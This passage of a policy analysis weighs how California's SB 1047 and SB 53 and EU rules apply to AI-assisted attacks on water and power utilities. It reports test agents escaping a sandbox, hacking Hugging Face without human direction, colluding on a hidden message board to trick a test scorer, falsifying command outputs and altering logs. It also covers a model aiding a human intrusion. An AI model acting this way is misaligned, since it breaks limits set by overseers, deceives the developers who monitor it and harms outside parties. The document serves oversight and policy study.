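A lack of knowledge about industrial processes may not hinder the most capable states much. Kaspersky's review includes fast16, a sabotage program whose core parts date from 2005. It secretly altered the results of engineering simulations, and parts of it acted only on calculations relevant to nuclear weapons. Its developers had rare expertise long before language models existed. A model with knowledge of industrial processes would be more useful to people like the developers of ZionSiphon, who had a motive but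 apparently lacked that knowledge.

### What cases can't establish

Dragos estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of tool development to hours, but nobody can tell what the attacker would have done without it. The attacker might have stolen the same data a few weeks later with ready-made hacking tools, in which case AI provided little uplift, or might have given up at the first difficulty, in which case it provided a great deal. AI made no difference to the result at the gateway, because the attacker did not get past the password.

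The known cases also don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. Gambit found the Mexican campaign because the attacker's conversations were exposed online. A more careful attacker would have kept them private, or used an open-weight model so that no AI company had a copy either. One known case suggests about two AI-assisted intrusions at utilities in total if investigators find such evidence in half of them, and about fifty if they find it in 2%.

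AI companies can sometimes detect attacks that the victims miss. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted a campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers manipulated Claude into trying to break into 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers said a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices (equipment that filters network traffic). Claims Journal, which describes both incidents, does not say whether any targets were utilities.

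The cases that become public are probably unrepresentative. Attackers who leave their conversations exposed may be less skilled than those who don't, so the known cases may understate what a good attacker can do with AI. But security companies have little reason to publicise an intrusion in which a model gave useless advice, so the public cases would make AI look more helpful than it usually is.

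The companies that publish these reports also have a commercial interest in them. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, used Monterrey to argue that prevention alone is increasingly inadequate and that utilities also need to detect intruders inside their control networks. That may be good advice, but Monterrey is an odd example of it, because a preventive measure, a password, stopped the attack on the gateway.

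Dragos also advertises "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" on a promotional page, although its analysts found no evidence that the attacker ever got into one. But the company does not exaggerate every threat. Wylie publicly dismissed ZionSiphon as hype, even though alarm about malware that poisons drinking water would presumably have brought the company business.

AI companies have an incentive to understate their models' role in attacks, since a report that their model helped attack a water utility could drive away customers and lead to regulation. OpenAI's first statement on the Mexican campaign mentioned refusals and banned accounts, but not the stolen material that GPT-4.1 had summarised for the attacker.

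## How the legal definitions apply to real and hypothetical attacks

In 2026 an intruder failed to reach the controls of Monterrey's water system, unknown attackers disrupted waterworks in Minnesota, and OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. None of these attacks did enough harm to meet the thresholds in SB 1047 or SB 53, although some might have been reportable. A large blackout could meet SB 1047's threshold but not SB 53's.

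No court has applied any of these definitions to an attack on a power grid or water system, and SB 1047 never became law. The table therefore gives the most likely readings. It covers only harm that has already happened.

| Case | SB 1047: critical harm? | SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk? | EU: serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | No, the attack on the plant failed | No, and a human directed the attack | Not for the plant; possibly for the stolen data |
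| Minnesota | No, losses too small and no known AI role | No, for the same reasons | No known AI role, and service returned |
| Hugging Face | No, losses too small | No, losses too small | Doubtful, but probably a reportable breach under the Code of Practice |
| One-day blackout, human following a model's precise instructions | Yes, if customers' losses count | No | Serious, but arguably reversible |
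| One-day blackout, agent acting alone | Yes, if customers' losses count | Only with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a higher estimate of losses | Serious, but arguably reversible |

### Monterrey and Minnesota

At Monterrey the attacker never got past the gateway's password, so the water plant suffered no harm that any of the laws would cover. Even a successful break-in might not have qualified under SB 53, because a human ran the campaign. Losing Monterrey's water probably would not have had the debilitating effect in California that SB 1047's critical infrastructure clause required, so the attorney general would have had to rely on the bill's clause for other grave harms.

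The stolen data could matter more in Europe, where the definition of a serious incident includes a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. That might cover a mass theft of tax records. Nobody has tested whether the duty to report extends to an attack in Mexico.

All three definitions require the use of a model, and no investigator has found that the Minnesota attackers used one. Even with evidence of AI use, the attacks would probably still not meet the definitions. The Value of Water Campaign estimates that a day without water costs roughly $134 per person. At that rate, thirty towns the size of Braham would lose about $7 million in a full day, less than 2% of SB 1047's threshold, and the real outages were shorter.

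### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with agents that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited flaws in a shared internal service to get online, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

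The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

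SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, but three of them apply only if there is a death, an injury or catastrophic losses. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that only the remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, might apply.

The case that the agents were deceptive has grown stronger since July. METR and Redwood later found that agents had falsified the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts and had altered some activity logs. But the falsified outputs were easy-to-notice tests, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. The attorney general could answer that the program was one of OpenAI's controls.

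The law also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill.

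The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the incident, which caused limited monetary harm and no injuries, was too remote from mass death or destruction. The agents had just carried out a cyberattack without human direction, conduct that SB 53 specifically lists, but breaking into an AI platform is weak evidence that the same agents could kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

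California's emergency office did not think a report was due. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings sixteen days later. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that it would have required OpenAI to report it. The bill the California Legislature passed had a separate category, "artificial intelligence safety incident", which required only a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm. The increase could come from a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", or from a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the incident, and neither requires an injury. OpenAI could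 still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report such an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced it the next day, well within that limit. But one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. If that was enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, OpenAI would have had to report it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

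OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act excludes models still in research, but this exclusion might not cover the whole attack. METR and Redwood attributed roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exclusion would not cover that share if the model was already on the European market.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". That wording fits the Hugging Face case well but attacks on utilities poorly, since it might not cover an agent that broke into a pumping station and stopped the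 pumps without reading any files.

### Failed attacks as evidence of risk

An attack that does too little harm to count as a catastrophe can still affect what a developer must do, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of future harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a near miss is often the best evidence available before a disaster.

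After July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that an unsupervised cyberattack by its test agents was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the risk of a catastrophe was not material, since SB 53 sets no minimum probability. Companies could disagree, for example, about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 people is material.

The attack happened during OpenAI's internal use of its models, so it is also relevant to the risk summaries that large developers send to the state. These must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the text reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, a company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously.

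The Monterrey attack falls outside SB 53 because a human directed it. However, Claude identified the industrial gateway without being asked to look for one, and a developer should take that into account when estimating what an unsupervised agent might do inside a utility's network.

The Minnesota attacks could inform a developer's risk assessment even if they involved no AI. They showed that many controllers were reachable from the internet and that changing a few settings could stop a town's pumps. A developer would underestimate the risk if it assumed that its model would first have to defeat strong defences.

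### What a one-day blackout would cost

Suppose an attack cuts off 2 million customers for 24 hours, and each would have used 1.2 kilowatts on average. The lost supply is:

2,000,000 × 1.2 kW × 24 hours = 57,600 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Economists price a blackout using the value of lost load, which is what the missing electricity would have been worth to the people who needed it. At an assumed $10,000 per MWh, the blackout would cost $576 million, or $288 per customer. That exceeds SB 1047's $500 million threshold, before adjustment for inflation, but not SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

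The value of lost load varies with who loses power and for how long, so a different assumption could easily reverse either result.

| Assumed value per MWh | Cost of the blackout | Over $500 million? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $288 million | No | No |
| $10,000 | $576 million | Yes | No |
| $20,000 | $1.15 billion | Yes | Yes |

The cost passes $500 million at about $8,700 per MWh and $1 billion at about $17,400 per MWh. Neither definition specifies a value per MWh, so in a dispute the state and the developer would probably each present an economist's estimate.

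How long the blackout lasts matters just as much. At $10,000 per MWh, this blackout costs $24 million an hour, so it reaches SB 1047's threshold after about 21 hours and SB 53's after about 42. On the same assumptions, the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut off power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, cost at most about $16 million.

### Whether lost output is property damage

All of these totals assume that customers' losses count. Nearly all of the $576 million is inconvenience and lost business for customers. The utility's unsold electricity comes to about $17 million, at an assumed retail price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the attackers only opened breakers, they may have broken no equipment.

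SB 1047 referred to "damage", which leaves room to include economic losses such as lost sales. SB 53 refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", which is narrower than the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) paraphrase, "economic damages". A restaurant's spoiled food is plainly lost property, but its lost sales are harder to fit under that wording.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lost income would have fitted that phrase more easily, and a court might infer from its removal that lawmakers wanted to exclude such losses.

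However, SB 53 arguably covers some purely financial losses. It counts intangible property, and lawmakers would hardly have needed to exclude falls in share prices if purely financial losses never counted.

California's courts already distinguish lost income from damaged property in negligence cases. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not sue for lost income alone. The ruling is only a rough guide to SB 53, because it concerned whom a company must compensate, not how to measure a catastrophe. The narrow reading of the law still seems more likely, and under it a blackout would usually have to destroy expensive equipment or hurt more than 50 people to qualify.

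### How much of the attack a human runs

Suppose the same blackout seriously injures 60 people, for example because home medical equipment stops working. That meets SB 53's harm threshold regardless of financial losses, so whether the law's definition covers the attack depends on what the human did.

SB 53 covers an AI agent that opens a power grid's circuit breakers during an unsupervised test, but it does not cover a saboteur who opens them himself following an AI model's instructions.

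Attacks with partial human oversight are harder to classify. An agent might propose each step and need the saboteur's approval, as Booz Allen's factory test required a person's approval for physical actions. An engineer who understands the steps and sometimes refuses them is clearly supervising, but a novice who approves everything without understanding it may not be providing "meaningful" oversight. On that reading, SB 53 would cover the novice's attack but not the engineer's, even if the agent did the same things in both.

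SB 1047's clause on autonomous crimes would have applied to AI acting with "limited" human oversight, so it could have covered an agent that a saboteur checked once a day. Under SB 53, that daily check might put the attack outside the definition.

It is also unclear whose oversight matters. OpenAI employees ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they did not know what the agents were doing. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the team had received an alert and ignored it, OpenAI could have claimed that humans were supervising the agents. A court should probably reject that claim, because otherwise ineffective monitoring would help a developer avoid the definition. A more sensible test is whether someone knew enough about the agent's conduct to stop it and had a real chance to do so.

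### When a model has materially contributed

The test under SB 53 is whether the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 1047 covered harms a model "caused or materially enabled". Neither phrase requires the model to be the only cause. If an attacker used a model to find a water company's controls and got in with a default password, both the model and the company's carelessness contributed.

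In California negligence cases, courts usually ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The test excludes trivial contributions and, ordinarily, harm that would have happened anyway. If a court borrowed it for an AI-enabled attack, the court would need to know how much the attacker could have done without the model, which researchers try to estimate in uplift studies.

Suppose an attacker's chance of causing a blackout is 1% without an AI model and 3% with one. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, two of every three successful attacks would have failed without it, so any given successful attack more likely than not depended on the model. If the model raises the chance only to 1.5%, just one of every three successful attacks would have failed without it. American courts have sometimes used similar reasoning in toxic exposure cases, asking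 whether a chemical at least doubled the risk of a disease.

"Contribute" may require less than this. A model that wrote part of an attacker's software contributed to the attack in the everyday sense, even if the attacker could have written it himself a week later. Time savings, such as those Dragos estimated at Monterrey, are especially hard to classify. Faster work may determine whether an attack succeeds if it lets the attacker strike before a utility fixes a flaw, but it may change only the date if the flaw would have stayed open for years.

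### One campaign or many incidents

SB 53 counts only harm from a "single incident", while SB 1047 covered a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Suppose one unsupervised agent attacks 40 small waterworks in one night and seriously injures two people in each town. No town comes near SB 53's threshold on its own, so the 80 injuries could meet it only if the 40 attacks were treated as a single incident.

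A court could treat the night's attacks as one incident, because the same agent carried out one plan, or as 40, because each waterworks is a separate system with separate victims. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft supports counting 40. SB 1047's wording would have let the state add up the attacks, although the state might still have had to show that such small waterworks were critical infrastructure.

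The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, but their shared message board makes it look more like a single incident. Investigators have not established that the same culprit was behind every attack in Minnesota. If several groups had independently used the same model against different towns, their attacks would probably not count as a "single incident", even on a generous reading of the term.

When one attack causes a blackout that spreads from one utility to the next, the damage is easier to treat as a single incident than damage from separate attacks. If an agent blacks out three cities on three different nights and causes $400 million of property damage each time, the total is $1.2 billion. That exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold only if the three blackouts count as a single incident.

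### Information available elsewhere

The techniques Claude used at Monterrey were publicly documented, and it read the gateway vendor's manual. A developer could therefore argue that any resulting harm came from public information. But Claude also ran commands and tried passwords, and the exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53 would not cover those actions.

The 17,000-line program Claude wrote for the attacker is a harder case. Code is arguably information, and no identical program was available online, but existing hacking tools may do much the same jobs. SB 53 excludes information available in "a substantially similar form". A court might apply that exclusion if it compared what the program and the tools do, but not if it compared their code. Under SB 1047, the test would have been whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere, and someone able to find a dozen separate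 tools might still be unable to combine them into one that worked.

Neither exclusion specifies when the information has to be public. Security companies and government agencies often publish detailed accounts after an attack, so a method that only a model could supply in January may be easy to find by March. For an attack that has already happened, it is sensible to ask whether the information was public when the attacker received the model's help. Otherwise, publishing a warning to other utilities could give the developer a defence it didn't have on the day of the attack.

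## Whether duties on model developers can protect utilities

A legal duty protects a utility only if whoever has the duty can stop the attack. Lawmakers could put duties on the developer of the model an attacker uses, or on the utility being attacked. Governments and AI companies can also give utilities and their suppliers early access to the strongest models, so they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

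### The argument for each approach

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for duties on developers. It says that models able to find software flaws at scale make it more important to protect hospitals and the energy grid. Its proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, governments could block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would bind Anthropic itself, though they would also bind its main rivals.

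The best argument for placing duties on developers is that one safeguard can apply to many attackers. The United States has more than 153,000 drinking water systems, while only a few companies build the most capable models. If one of them stops its model from helping with sabotage, that restriction applies to every user, whichever utility they want to attack. Developers are also best placed to stop their own test agents from attacking outsiders, the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

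Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, wants infrastructure operators and their suppliers to install software updates faster, divide their networks and keep safe copies of system settings. He doesn't call for new laws, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make cybersecurity checks at water utilities compulsory in 2023. Known attacks on water systems support this focus on operators because they mostly used exposed devices and weak passwords. Taking a controller off the public internet protects it whether the attacker has a frontier model, an open-weight model or an ordinary script.

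OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues for "democratizing" AI-powered defence. Daniel Castro, president of a Washington think tank, argues for urgency in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) because he expects America's adversaries to have the same technology within months, whatever the country does. If he is right, defenders gain more by using their lead than by trying to prolong it. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast also wants wider access but objects to AI companies deciding privately who gets it.

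### What the companies' thresholds measure

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treat cyberattacks quite differently.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Mentions attacks on infrastructure? |
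|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers, from help with known methods to unaided attacks on well-protected targets | "Critical systems", but not power or water |
| Google | One level: enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No |
| Anthropic | None | No |

OpenAI's lowest tier includes technical help with active attacks that use known methods. The July 2026 attacks on American water systems used such methods, so a model could help someone repeat one and still be in that tier. A model that automated many such attacks might reach the middle tier, which covers removing obstacles to attacking at scale.

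The top tier depends on how well protected the target is. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Such a model can presumably also break into a town's badly protected waterworks. But a model well below the top tier may be able to do that too, and losing water would harm the town just as much.

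OpenAI's framework covers help to human attackers, which SB 53's definition leaves out. The framework includes it because it defines cyber offence largely in the words of the EU's Code of Practice. Since the framework is OpenAI's compliance document in both California and the EU, California could arguably enforce this commitment. OpenAI could reply that it made the commitment only to satisfy the EU.

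Google's threshold is closer to a measure of uplift, because it compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. The framework sets no number of deaths or dollar amount at which harm counts as severe, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a one-day blackout would qualify.

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by misaligned AI. It uses "catastrophic" only for harms such as existential threats, which are far worse than a regional blackout. Separate documents address SB 53's definition, and Anthropic says it does assess cyber offence under one of them, a compliance framework.

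The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its guidance *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers typically begin by identifying the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also block some uses that their frameworks don't mention. According to IT Brief New Zealand, automated filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are meant to stop activities including "cyber-physical sabotage". These filters may matter more to a utility than the wording of Anthropic's scaling policy.

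### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. The criteria match those for the top tier of OpenAI's governance framework, but the rating comes from a separate document, its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated at the lower "High" level, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

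OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating mainly on tests with ordinary software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The announcement describes no tests on industrial equipment, so the rating is evidence about Astra's ability to break into computers, the first stage of an attack on a utility. It doesn't show whether Astra could work out how to make a plant's water unsafe.

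OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It first gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users would get a version with those capabilities restricted. Safeguards can still fail. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, although other layers of protection back up the model's refusals.

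OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, as the agents at Hugging Face had done. In simulation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but a model may behave differently in a setting its developer didn't think to simulate.

The delay shows that a company's rules can change what it does, at least when it chooses to apply them. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the rules at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

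Companies can also drop promises that become inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its current policy promises delays only in limited circumstances, for example when the company has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a reasonable argument for a law that binds every developer, rather than relying on voluntary promises.

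### How soon open-weight models catch up

A developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that an attacker has downloaded. If open-weight models trail Astra on cyber tasks by four to seven months, the lag AISI estimated in July 2026, an open-weight model might match Astra between January and April 2027, though these dates are very rough.

Other estimates are similar but less rigorous. Castro put China three to six months behind. In a report on state cybersecurity, Jenkins (2026) cites experts who estimated that states had six to nine months before hackers got frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model without permission. This could shorten the gap.

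Safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers, and some won't be able to switch to open-weight models. Running a very large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, which can also watch for abuse. A capable group could probably get past these obstacles, but they might stop a novice.

Under its framework, Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If an equally capable model is already available with weak safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer followed it, a single open-weight release could weaken safeguards across the industry. Google says its measures protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

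A law could require every large developer in its jurisdiction to provide similar protection, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes a model's weights.

### What the law asks of utilities

American water utilities have few cybersecurity duties. Under a 2018 federal law, utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, and write an emergency plan. The law doesn't ban default passwords or set other minimum protections. It doesn't apply to Braham, which has about 1,700 residents.

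In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating these requirements. Some still used default passwords, and some had a single login for all staff. A missing section in a plan also counted as a violation, so the figure doesn't mean 70% were easy to break into.

That November, the EPA's inspector general published a more direct measure, an external scan of 1,062 water systems. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (about 9%). Those systems served about 26.6 million people. The scanned systems served more than 180,000 people each on average, so the results are weak evidence about small towns.

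The EPA had tried to go further in March 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two water industry associations joined the case. They objected that the EPA had imposed new duties without following the proper procedure, and that small systems would struggle with the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The dispute did not settle whether the checks would have worked.

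The power grid has stricter rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. They cover remote access, passwords, software updates and other matters, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But the standards apply to the bulk power system, meaning large power stations, high-voltage lines and the centres that control them. They don't cover most local distribution networks, which are the kind run by the Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015.

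Similar rules for every waterworks would be hard to carry out because many lack staff and money. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media about a Midwestern water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looked after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. A utility that large would normally have more IT staff, but the description fits many small ones. Watters wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional cooperation because he thinks most small utilities will never build their own security programmes.

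Public money is limited as well. Jenkins reports that state cybersecurity budgets were mostly flat or falling and state leaders were asking Congress to renew a $1 billion grant programme for state and local governments. If that money had been split equally among drinking water systems, each would have received about $6,500.

Some of the most useful precautions cost less than that. Changing a password is nearly free, and disconnecting a controller from the public internet is often cheap, though staff may then have to visit it in person. But someone first has to know that the controller is exposed. The same contractor may serve several utilities, so a duty on contractors and equipment makers could protect many of them at once, the same advantage that supporters claim for duties on AI developers. For example, lawmakers could require equipment makers to ship controllers without default passwords.

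### What early access can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By June this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and was expanding to infrastructure operators in more than 15 countries, according to Jenkins. OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

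Glasswing can help utilities that never use the model. According to a POWER article on the programme, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. Fixing it could help protect any utility with such a firewall. But the total of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, and attackers can still use a flaw until someone fixes it and utilities install the fix.

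President Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires the Homeland Security secretary to help infrastructure operators, including utilities, get cybersecurity tools and services. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also requires a 30-day government review before developers share new models with trusted partners. Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, thought 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but was far too little time for defenders to prepare a full response.

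Updates to control equipment often have to wait for a planned outage, and may also need the manufacturer's cooperation and a regulator's approval. According to POWER, an update can take months or years at substations and power stations. NERC's standards allow for such delays. Owners of the more important grid systems must check for new updates at least every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install them or plan another way to reduce the risk.

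Suppose a plant can install updates only during one planned outage a year, and updates become available at random times. If attackers got an equally capable open-weight model after four to seven months, about 67% of the flaws would still be open at the start of that period and 42% at the end. Publishing an update can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a programme that finds flaws quickly may increase the danger for plants that update slowly.

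AI can shorten part of this delay. POWER reports that models can now write usable fixes as well as find flaws, and that a leading Linux developer who had been skeptical came to accept that some of the fixes were good. But a model can't bring forward a planned outage. Simonovich also expects many suppliers to secure only their newer products and stop supporting older ones. Utilities would then have to protect the old equipment with firewalls and stricter limits on which programs can run.

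Early access is also of little use to a utility that can't act on the results. Garg pointed out that an organisation has to run the model, check its findings, decide which matter most and fix them across all its systems. A utility with one IT person would probably get more from a service that did this work than from access to Astra.

The July attackers did not need new flaws either, so early access mainly prepares utilities for attacks more advanced than those that have hit American water systems so far.

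### Where the approaches conflict and how they could fit together

Developers' safeguards can hinder defenders. A request to find a flaw in a pump controller looks much the same from the controller's manufacturer as from a saboteur, so a filter that blocks the saboteur may also block the manufacturer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop legitimate work.

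Verifying users' identities can reduce this conflict, but it works better for a few large organisations than for thousands of small ones. A small utility may also fail to keep its special access secure. If it has not changed the default password on its pumps, an attacker might well steal its login for a model with fewer safeguards.

It would be safer to give special access to equipment makers, the contractors who install their products, and state or regional security teams. They could examine controllers that many utilities use and pass on fixes or warnings. Jenkins reports that about a fifth of states are already adopting a "whole-of-state" approach, in which the state supports organisations outside its own government. A state or regional team could also find exposed devices for towns without security staff.

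Duties on developers and utilities can conflict when each side blames the other for an attack. Lawmakers can avoid some of this conflict by giving each side tasks that only it can do. For example, the developer can detect that someone is using its service to plan an attack, while the utility can make sure its staff can run the pumps by hand.

A hypothetical example shows why duties on model developers and duties on utilities are both useful. Of 100 attackers who could each disrupt a water system, 40 use no AI, 30 use an open-weight model and 30 use a closed one. Safeguards on the closed model that stop 90% of the last group prevent 27 attacks. If the utilities instead fix a weakness that half of the attackers rely on, they prevent 50. Doing both prevents about 64, if the same share of each group relies on that weakness.

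An attacker who can't get into one utility may try another, so better security at half the country's waterworks could prevent far fewer than half the attacks. Developers' safeguards would also prevent fewer attacks as more people moved to open-weight models. But they could still prevent some of the attacks that matter most if only closed models could help with the engineering stage.

At a December 1, 2026 panel on the risks of increasingly powerful AI, which included Comcast and OpenAI, experts urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more closely (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*). Developers could start by warning utilities of planned attacks, which SB 53 doesn't require them to do, although a small waterworks would need someone on duty to receive the warnings.
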